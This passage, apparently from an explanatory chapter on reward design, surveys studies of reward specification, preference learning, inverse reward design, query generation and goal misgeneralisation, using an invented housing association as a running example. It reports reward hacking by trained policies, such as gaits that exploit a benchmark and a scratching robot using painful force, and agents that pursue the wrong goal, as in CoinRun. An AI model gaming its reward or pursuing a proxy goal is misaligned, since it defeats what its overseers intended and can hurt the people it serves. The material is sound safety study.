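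The task used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had to set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and choose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and could train as many agents as they liked.

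Participants knew how the researchers would measure success, so they could have encoded the task exactly from the start by giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the algorithms on offer could learn from this reward. Yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as quenching thirst. The researchers calculated the best behaviour under each participant's final reward. For 53% of participants, this behaviour differed from what they wanted in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these flawed rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones.

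The main cause was that participants rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up its rewards. One gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers for the other two states. This order is sensible, but an agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 at every step, while a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1.0 a step, so the best policy under this reward was to drink for ever. Of the 30 participants, 83% described rating states this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

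The invented association could make the same mistake by giving a point for every courteous update. The system could then earn more points by sending five polite messages to a tenant with a broken boiler than by sending one message and getting the boiler repaired.

Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues retested every reward that participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of those algorithms. One participant's discarded reward scored 138,092 over training with one algorithm, while the reward they submitted scored 1,031. The retest ignored the algorithm and settings each person had chosen, so participants' own agents may not have done badly.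 But a reward that works today may stop working when the developer changes the training method. In a separate test that ranked 5,196 rewards, changing how much future rewards counted reordered them almost completely.

The study covered a single toy problem, and a one-hour session may encourage people to rush. But real projects are usually harder, because they rarely have a known measure of success.

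Language models can now write and revise rewards, which saves labour but doesn't solve the problem of judging the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such methods on simulated robots. On two tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors, but they also wrote simple scripts that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the benchmark's reward was clearly at fault. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The study also found that later revisions mostly adjusted coefficients, which can't supply a missing criterion such as a limit on force.

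### Measuring how well an objective matches a stakeholder

Developers commonly check a reward by training a policy on it and watching what happens. This is slow, and a bad result may be the fault of the training method. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking the reward before training. A stakeholder ranks some *trajectories*, which are records of what a system did from start to finish. The developer calculates the total reward of each trajectory, ranks them by that total, and compares the two rankings pair by pair. The *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

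$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders, $X_0$ is the number tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the stakeholder. The coefficient is 1 when the rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't change if the developer multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

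Their example is a self-driving car that receives a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so this reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. The four options (safe, parked, risky and crashed) form six pairs. The reward orders five of them correctly and reverses parked and risky, for a score of $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

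Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in a version of Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and chose the better of two rewards under each of three conditions. With only the two rewards to compare, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. They did so 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they saw the coefficients and a chart of the two rankings. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a seven-point scale, was 3.19 with the rewards alone, 1.96 with the coefficients, and 1.83 with the chart as well.

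These conditions were close to ideal. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A real stakeholder's ranking would contain mistakes and omissions, and the coefficient would reproduce them. The participants also didn't have to spend time producing the ranking.

Choosing between two rewards is easier than designing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing between two flags. This time, one of the researchers had compared pairs of video clips by eye, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on the final rewards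 touched down on the landing pad in 20% of attempts for the group without the coefficient and 63% for the group with it.

The difference was statistically significant but is based on very few people. The first group's average and its standard error were both 0.20. If the standard error is across participants, one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who saw it still changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

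This led the researchers to train reward models on a smooth version of the coefficient. The usual Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit when a confident prediction contradicts a person's choice, so a few careless choices can have a large effect on the model. The new loss is at most 2 for any pair. It did at least as well as the usual loss in three simulated tasks, and in a racing game it produced driving styles that differed more clearly according to the preferences in the data.

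In the invented association, the developer can calculate the coefficient for the rubric by hand. Staff rank four replies to the fuse-box request in this order: hazard and date, hazard only, date and courtesy, date only. The original weights give them 5, 3, 3 and 2 points. Five of the six pairs are in the staff's order and one is tied, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.91$. Raising the hazard's weight to 4 changes the scores to 6, 4, 3 and 2, which puts all six pairs in the staff's order and makes the coefficient 1.

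The original rubric's coefficient of 0.91 is high, but the one pair that the rubric failed to separate could decide whether a tenant hears about a fire risk. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so the developer should also read the mismatched pairs. The coefficient of 1 is partly circular, as the rise in kappa was, so Ruth and Colin should rank some replies that the developer sets aside until the weights are final.

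The developer then repeats the calculation with tenants. Suppose they agree with the staff except that they prefer the courteous reply with a date to the blunt warning. The original weights score 0.91 for them too, but the repaired weights score only 0.67, so correcting the rubric for staff has made it a worse match for tenants. The developer keeps the repaired weights because the association had already decided that qualified repair staff determine what counts as dangerous. The developer records both coefficients in the decision log, where the tenants' panel can see them and ask the manager to reconsider.

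## Choosing new examples that separate the objectives fitting the first ones

At the hypothetical housing association, "heating first" and "danger to health first" both still match the 40 winter requests. Another 40 requests from the next winter would barely help the developer choose between them, since the two objectives would agree on most of those too. The developer needs cases on which the objectives disagree, and may have to invent them.

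### Why demonstrations never settle the reward

A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any demonstration. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) use *degeneracy* for the general problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture on that paper, Parr (2024) asks what people are optimising when they ride a bicycle, a task that is easier to demonstrate than to specify.

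Ng and Russell prefer candidate rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. They also add a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in most situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These preferences produce a usable answer, but they come from the developer rather than from the demonstrator's behaviour.

Ruling out the zero reward leaves many others. Suppose that in the invented association a request can be reported, visited or repaired, and that points earned one step later count for 90% as much. The first reward gives 10 points for a repair and nothing for a visit. The second gives 4.5 for a visit and 5 for a repair, and deducts 5 if the worker leaves without repairing anything. A visit followed by a repair is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the second. A visit without a repair is worth 0 under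 the first and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 under the second. The same actions are therefore best under both, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

This is an example of *potential shaping*. It turns a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the situation before action $a$, $s'$ is the situation after it, $\gamma$ is the discount (0.9 here), and $\Phi$ is any number attached to each situation (here 5 for "visited" and 0 for the others). Potential shaping does no harm, because it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

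Other ambiguities are dangerous. Suppose the association's only electrician fixes 80% of faults at the first visit. A sensible reward gives 10 points for a fixed fault and 0 for an unfixed one. An absurd reward gives 5 for a fixed fault and 20 for an unfixed one. Both average 8 points per visit, and they lead to identical decisions as long as she is the only electrician. Then the association hires a trainee who fixes 50%. The trainee's visits average 5 points under the sensible reward and 12.5 under the absurd one, so an assistant with the absurd reward would send the trainee whenever it could.

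Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next situations without changing the average. They prove that when the chances of each outcome differ between training and use, a reward learned from data with this ambiguity can take any average value. The ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome.

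They also work out what several kinds of evidence leave open, even in unlimited supply and with people who behave exactly as the learning method assumes:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The complete policy of someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The complete policy of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
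| Comparisons of any fragments of behaviour, with more mistakes when the two are close | Only the reward for events that can't happen |
| Comparisons of any fragments, without mistakes | At least the scale of the reward, and sometimes more |

Comparisons in which people sometimes make mistakes are more informative than comparisons without mistakes. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference for one option implies a difference of one point, whereas a unanimous preference shows which option is better but not by how much. This advantage disappears if people's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

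A developer rarely needs to know the exact reward. Write $f(R)$ for the evidence that reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for what the developer wants from it, such as the best policy. If $R^*$ is the true reward, the remaining ambiguity is harmless when every reward $R'$ satisfies

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Most of the sources that Skalse and colleagues examine pass this test when the goal is to find the best policy in the environment that supplied the evidence. Error-free comparisons can fail it. If staff rank a repair today above a repair on Friday, and a repair on Friday above no repair, the developer still can't tell whether they would prefer a certain repair on Friday to an even chance of a repair today or none at all.

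Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out objectives that the other doesn't. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, and suggest drawing on several environments instead. For the invented association, judgements about July would therefore reduce the ambiguity more than analysing January by another method.

### What one well-chosen case can do

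Suppose the developer sets aside the staff's written rules for the moment, to see what their judgements of cases establish. Three objectives fit the winter records: heating faults first, risk to the tenant first, and oldest complaint first. The developer has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of one third. Bayes' rule then says how an answer should change these probabilities. If $O$ is an objective and $y$ is the staff's answer,

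$$P(O \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid O)\,P(O)}{\sum_{O'} P(y \mid O')\,P(O')}.$$

The developer first shows staff another winter case, a boiler that failed nine days ago in a flat with a newborn. It is a heating fault, dangerous, and the oldest request in the queue, so someone following any of the three objectives would call it urgent with a probability of, say, 0.95. Staff call it urgent. The update multiplies each objective's probability of one third by 0.95 and divides by the same total, so all three stay at one third, and would even after a hundred such cases.

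The developer then mocks up a request dated July. A lift has failed in a block where a wheelchair user lives on the fourth floor, and several older requests are waiting. Staff call this urgent too.

| Objective | Probability before | Chance of calling the lift urgent | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating faults first | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 4% |
| Risk to the tenant first | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 72% |
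| Oldest complaint first | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 24% |

The result depends on the chances in the third column, which are the developer's estimates. If the estimate for "oldest complaint first" were 0.6 instead of 0.3, its final probability would be 39%, and "risk to the tenant first" would have 58%. The case would still nearly eliminate "heating faults first", which no winter request could do.

The rule can only divide probability among the listed objectives. Suppose staff call a broken door-entry panel urgent, although each of the three objectives gives that answer a chance of only 0.1. The objectives' probabilities stay the same, but the answer is a strong sign that staff care about something the developer hasn't listed, perhaps burglary. So the developer should look at how surprising each answer was as well as the final probabilities.

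### Treating a written reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies when a designer writes the objective directly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly by dirt paths and to stay off the grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and a robot that takes her reward literally may later drive through lava.

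*Inverse reward design* assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\bar\varphi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows $\tilde w$ in that environment, such as how many grass squares it crosses. Then

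$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\; w^* \cdot \bar\varphi(\tilde w)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule reverses this to give the probability of each possible $w^*$:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\; w^* \cdot \bar\varphi(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w^*)}\;P(w^*).$$

The term $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. Without it, the method would favour rewards that score all behaviour highly, whatever Alice wrote. Calculating it exactly is usually impractical because each alternative reward requires solving a planning problem. One approximation sums over only a sample of the alternatives. Another treats the behaviour produced by Alice's reward as $\beta$ demonstrations from her, then applies inverse reinforcement learning.

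No behaviour in the training environment touches lava, so the lava entry in $\bar\varphi(\tilde w)$ is zero whatever Alice writes. The lava weight drops out of both formulas, so its probability distribution stays as wide as at the start. The distribution for the grass weight narrows, because different grass weights would have produced different paths.

The robot then has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a short cut across lava saves 2 points of travel, and the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average value of the short cut is 2, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible weights and choose the path with the best worst case. The worst case across the lava is −8, so the robot goes round.

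They tested this on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in use. The robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training but disagreed about lava, which one of them registered as the target. The robot chose a target on which both agreed. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava. The method worked almost as well when the designer's reward used these numbers directly, but worse when the reward relied on a classifier that assigned every square to a known terrain type.

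No real designers took part, and the method assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of features. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected the method to be used mainly for deciding what to ask the designer next. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up this suggestion and doesn't require a weighted sum, as long as Bayesian inference over the possible rewards remains feasible.

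Caution is also harder to define for the invented association than for a robot on a grid. The robot can go round the lava, but the association's assistant has to put every repair request somewhere in the queue, and putting an unfamiliar one last could be the most dangerous choice. The nearest equivalent to going round is to pass unfamiliar requests to a member of staff.

Designers can make their own uncertainty easier to handle by writing a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards by treating each as an observation of the same intent, and reports less work for designers and better performance. The association's developer could write one set of weights that orders a typical January queue correctly and another for July, then look for an objective that explains both, but this only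 helps if someone has thought to consider July.

### How people demonstrate when they mean to teach

Most demonstrations record people doing a job, but people who want to teach the job choose different examples. If a teacher wants to convey "even numbers", both {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are correct, but a learner who sees only the first set will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2".

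*Showing versus Doing* models a teacher as someone who picks a course of action $\tau$ because of what an observer would infer from it. If $P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau)$ is the probability that an observer would assign to the true reward $R$ after seeing $\tau$, the teacher chooses $\tau$ with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau')^{\alpha}}.$$

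At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher increasingly picks the most informative demonstration.

Two experiments tested the model, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one if a partner who saw their moves could work out which goal was right. Walking straight to the goal would eventually reveal it, but the people who were teaching more often took a route that ruled out the other goals early, averaging 1.82 such routes per goal compared with 1.05 for the other group. Some of the people teaching also swerved on the way to the third goal, for which the model predicted no difference, perhaps to signal that they were now heading straight for it.

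The second experiment involved a rule that a learner could apply elsewhere. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose people two points, giving eight possible rules. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while those who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. The teachers also walked in loops over safe tiles, revisiting places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. The two groups earned about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program recovered the rules better from the teaching demonstrations, although it was not designed to account for teaching.

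The invented association's 40 records are demonstrations of doing, since staff were handling whatever arrived that winter. The developer can easily get demonstrations meant to teach by asking staff, "Which five requests would you show a new colleague to explain what urgent means?" Colin might include a cold flat with a newborn, a cold flat with nobody living in it, and a burning smell in August. Together, these would help the developer distinguish heating from danger more than another month of records would.

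### When the learner misjudges whether someone is teaching

A learner can get more from a demonstration by assuming that the person chose it to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its example, a robot may walk on pavement but has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to walk on either, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

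Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees someone walk on the pavement. If it assumes that the person was just walking, the chance falls to one third. If it assumes that the person was teaching, the chance falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the robot wrongly assumes teaching, it rules out something that may be true, and further demonstrations can't easily correct it. Wrongly assuming that the person was just walking only makes the robot slower to reach the right conclusion.

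Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the person and the learner share the same measure of success, $U$. Write $H$ for the person and $L$ for the learner. The subscript says whether the person is doing or teaching, or which of these the learner assumes. Then

$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, L_{\text{teach}}) \geq U(H_{\text{teach}}, L_{\text{do}}) \geq U(H_{\text{do}}, L_{\text{do}}) \geq U(H_{\text{do}}, L_{\text{teach}}).$$

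The outer two inequalities hold because each learner is the best possible response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because someone who adapts their demonstrations for a simple learner does at least as well with that learner as someone who doesn't. So a learner that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't.

Milli and Dragan then applied both learners, one that assumes the person is teaching and one that doesn't, to the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the first learner did worse with people who weren't teaching than the second did with people who were. More surprisingly, the first also did slightly worse than the second with people who *were* teaching, though the difference wasn't significant. They suspect this is because people differ in how much they teach, and found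 some support for that explanation, but estimating how much each person was teaching didn't solve the problem.

A developer should therefore read demonstrations literally unless there is good evidence otherwise, and put the effort into helping people teach. The invented winter records contain no lift failures because no lift broke down that winter. A learner that mistook them for a lesson would conclude that lifts don't matter, because it would expect a good teacher to include any important lift failure.

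### Inventing behaviour for people to judge

Staff may not think of the cases that would separate the remaining objectives, and waiting for them to happen is slow and sometimes dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that invents the cases:

1. The developer records behaviour in the environment, such as random driving in a racing game, and trains a model to predict what happens after each action.
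2. A few labelled demonstrations provide a starting point for several reward models, which differ only in their random starting values.
3. The program searches the predictive model for courses of action that would be useful to ask about.
4. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. The program refits the reward models to all the labels and returns to step 3, until the user is satisfied with what the models predict.

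An agent acts in the real environment only after that, using the predictive model to plan and the reward models to score its plans. The program can therefore collect feedback on a crash without causing one. Crashes can still occur in step 1 if the exploration is careless.

Step 3 uses four criteria, each with its own question. The last column adapts them to the invented association, where the assistant outputs an ordered list with draft replies.

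| Criterion | Purpose | Invented housing association |
|---|---|---|
| The reward models disagree most | Settle cases where current evidence runs out | A list headed by the July lift failure |
| Predicted reward is highest | Expose reward hacking before training exploits it | The list the model scores best, which may turn out to put every radiator first |
| Predicted reward is lowest | Collect examples of danger, which are rare in records | A reply that tells a tenant to open the fuse box |
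| The behaviour is least like anything labelled so far | Cover ground that the other criteria miss | A wasps' nest above a nursery |

A search for unusual behaviour can easily produce nonsense, such as a blurred picture of a car in two places at once. ReQueST therefore chooses the course of action that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how well $\tau$ meets one of the criteria and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the predictive model. With $\lambda = 0$, realism doesn't count. With a large $\lambda$, the program asks only about ordinary events. The best value differed between tasks. Recognising handwritten digits worked best with a moderate value. In the racing game, users would have struggled to judge unrealistic scenes, so Reddy and colleagues allowed only sequences that the predictive model considered possible.

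The most striking results come from a navigation task. During training, the agent started in one corner of a square, near its goal and far from a trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model identified 100% of unsafe positions, and the agent never entered the trap. The baseline methods collected feedback only on behaviour that occurred in the training environment. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

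The task also shows how asking about positions with high predicted reward can correct a reward model. In the demonstrations, the good positions were up and to the right of the neutral ones, so the first reward models predicted even higher reward further in that direction. ReQueST's early high-reward questions were therefore about the far corner. The user labelled those positions neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

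The users were simulated by a program that labelled each step from the true reward, so the labels had no errors from misread scenes, tiredness or changing criteria. The navigation task was also an easy case for the method. Reddy and colleagues programmed the agent's movement directly instead of learning it and set $\lambda$ to zero, so ReQueST could generate queries about any point on the map, including the trap. They describe this setup as a sanity check. ReQueST's advantage over the baselines probably comes mostly from that freedom, because a method that picked positions at random across the map also learned the task, but more slowly. When Reddy and colleagues ran the digit and navigation tests in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. In the racing game, however, the training and test environments were identical and ReQueST still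 beat both baselines, whose queries rarely covered unsafe driving.

The value of each criterion depended on the task. Leaving out disagreement hurt performance in the digit and navigation tasks, while leaving out low predicted reward hurt most in the racing game, where dangerous situations were otherwise rare. Questions about novel digits helped at first but then became repetitive. A program can only generate questions about things its predictive model covers. In the digit task, ReQueST had labels for the digits 5 to 9, and it could generate pictures of 0 to 4 only because its model had been trained on unlabelled pictures of all ten.

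### A test with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the method with people supplying all the data. An agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena, one of them behind a gate that opened with a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to be thorough and stay safe. These 160 hours were used to train the predictive model. A contractor then spent eight hours watching 500 short invented clips and drawing a curve for each, between −1 and 1, to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. In a second round, a contractor spent two hours on 200 clips for which the reward model predicted very high or very low rewards.

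The resulting agent fell off the edge between 3 and 20 times less often during training than an agent that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which had to fall more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent performed worse, however, eating two apples on average while the ordinary agent ate all three. Its performance stopped improving after the reward model had received about 250 curves, which is surprisingly few.

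These results show that people can judge invented scenes well enough for the method to work, but not that it discovers what people want. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors how to draw the curves, with higher values nearer to an apple and negative values near danger. Only one contractor drew curves in each round, so contractors had no chance to disagree.

The instructions were also flawed because they rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent could earn the most by standing beside one and never eating it. The researchers fixed this by hand, adding a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the apple was gone. Invented cases are also of little use if hardly any contain the event that matters. When the researchers tried the original method's simpler labels of good, neutral and unsafe, the agent barely managed to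 eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers give no warning. A person can mark a robot as getting too close to an edge, but a robot that holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. And the method depends on people recognising danger when they see it. In the invented association, a tenant can't label a yellow boiler flame as unsafe unless someone has told her what it means.

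### Finding disagreements with language models

Current language models represent enough of the world to generate a repair request set in any season, without 160 hours of exploration. In GATE, for instance, a model generated cases for people to judge. The remaining task is to choose the cases worth asking about.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applies the disagreement criterion to written specifications of how a chatbot should behave. The researchers generated scenarios from pairs of values, had 12 leading models respond to each, and scored how strongly each response favoured either value. The models disagreed strongly on 43,960 scenarios. The five OpenAI models disagreed strongly on 26,295, although OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same specification. Such disagreement may reveal a passage in the specification that supports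 more than one reading.

Disagreement between two models only suggests which cases to examine, because the models may also differ through chance differences in training or because one is weaker. Agreement is even less conclusive, because models trained on similar text may share a misreading of the specification, and this method would never select the cases that reveal it.

A question can also cover a group of cases at once. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) work on programs that a computer writes from an ambiguous description, which many different programs may fit. Their tool, Socrates, groups candidate programs that behave similarly and gives the user a multiple-choice question about the groups. Each option is a *Hoare triple*, which states what will be true after a program runs if a given condition was true before. The researchers argue that labelled examples,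 the usual alternative, are error-prone and may not capture what the user wants.

In the invented association, the developer might use such a question to ask how to rank a request about a failed lift when a tenant can't use the stairs. The options could be to rank it above all heating faults, by date, or below all heating faults. One answer covers hundreds of possible requests. But people may interpret an option differently, as they did the hashtag rule in the EvalGen study, so the developer should then show them one or two concrete requests to which their answer applies.

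### Choosing the association's next question

After the lift failure, the association's developer still gives "oldest complaint first" a probability of 24%. A language model drafts further requests, and the developer estimates how likely someone with each objective is to call each request urgent. Before asking staff anything, the developer can calculate how much each question should reduce the uncertainty. Entropy, which measures this uncertainty, was 1.58 bits when the three objectives were equally likely and is now 1.02 bits.

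| Mocked-up request | Heating first | Risk first | Oldest first | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm radiator, reported this morning | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 bits |
| Dripping tap, reported six weeks ago | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 bits |
| Burning smell from a fuse box, reported this morning | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.54 bits |

Asking about the radiator would have been useful at the start, but it mainly tests "heating first", which the answer about the lift has already made unlikely. Asking about the burning smell is now the best choice. If staff call it urgent, the probability of "risk to the tenant first" rises to 96%. If they don't, the probability of "oldest complaint first" rises to 74%, though the developer should first check that they noticed the smell.

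Entropy gives equal weight to all differences between objectives. Reddy and colleagues describe a better standard, the *value of information*, which is how much an answer would improve the system's later behaviour. They consider it too hard to calculate for realistic tasks, but a developer can apply it roughly. A question whose answer determines whether a tenant waits with a burning fuse box deserves priority over one that determines the order of two dripping taps, even if both would reduce entropy equally.

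The developer should also ask the tenants and keep separate probabilities for each group. If the tenants' answers point to "oldest complaint first" while the staff's point to risk, the groups want different things, and further examples won't remove the conflict.

So far, only the developer's estimate of the objective has changed. A model trained on the original 40 records would still learn from a winter in which heating and danger went together. The developer therefore adds the lift and fuse-box requests to the training data, labels them as invented, and includes the staff's verdicts. The developer also adds enough variations of these requests to influence training, since two unusual cases among 40 ordinary ones might have little effect.

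## Testing whether the learned system keeps to the intent in new situations

By July the invented housing association has trained its assistant on the winter records, the rubric, and the made-up requests about the lift and the fuse box. Tenants are now writing about window locks and wasps. If the assistant puts a dangerous request near the bottom of the list, the developer needs to know the cause before trying to fix the mistake.

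A useful first check is to score both the mistake and the right answer with the training objective. If the mistake scores as well or better, the objective is wrong for this case, and more training could make the assistant worse. If the right answer scores higher, the objective is right for this case and the problem is in what the system learned. The system may lack the skill or knowledge to handle the case, or it may be using its skill to pursue another goal.

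### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this last kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but they put it elsewhere in the tests. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

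The reward was correct on every training level, but going right earned as much as getting the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues count a low test score as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent seems more like it is pursuing some goal than following an arbitrary policy, so falling into the first pit would be a different kind of failure.

The agent missed the coin much less often in the tests when it was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and more variety in training helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

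An average score can hide the fact that a system has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right got the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. A team should therefore work out what score a system with the suspected wrong goal would get. In the invented association, a system that had learned "heating first" would place many summer requests correctly by accident, because most of them are neither urgent nor about heating.

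Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy, an algorithm that compared the training levels with unlabelled images from new levels and produced two candidate goals. It then showed a person a typical image of success under each goal. After the person picked the right one, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without asking a person to choose, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary to a company that employs some of the researchers, so the result is hard to check independently.

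### How many unusual cases training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including rare cases in training may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose the reward for each case lies between 0 and 1, and the true goal and a rival goal call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the training cases. A policy that pursues the rival goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those cases, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. In practice, training stops within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the training score gives no reason to reject the rival goal. For example, if unusual cases make up 1% of the data and the tolerance is 2%, a system can get every unusual case wrong and still look fully trained.

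Their alternative is to train against *regret*, the difference between what a policy earns in a case and what the best policy would have earned there. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward to expect from policy $\pi$ in case $\theta$, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

and training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. A policy with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the cases that expose it, however rare they are. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best by this measure also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mixture of the cases covered.

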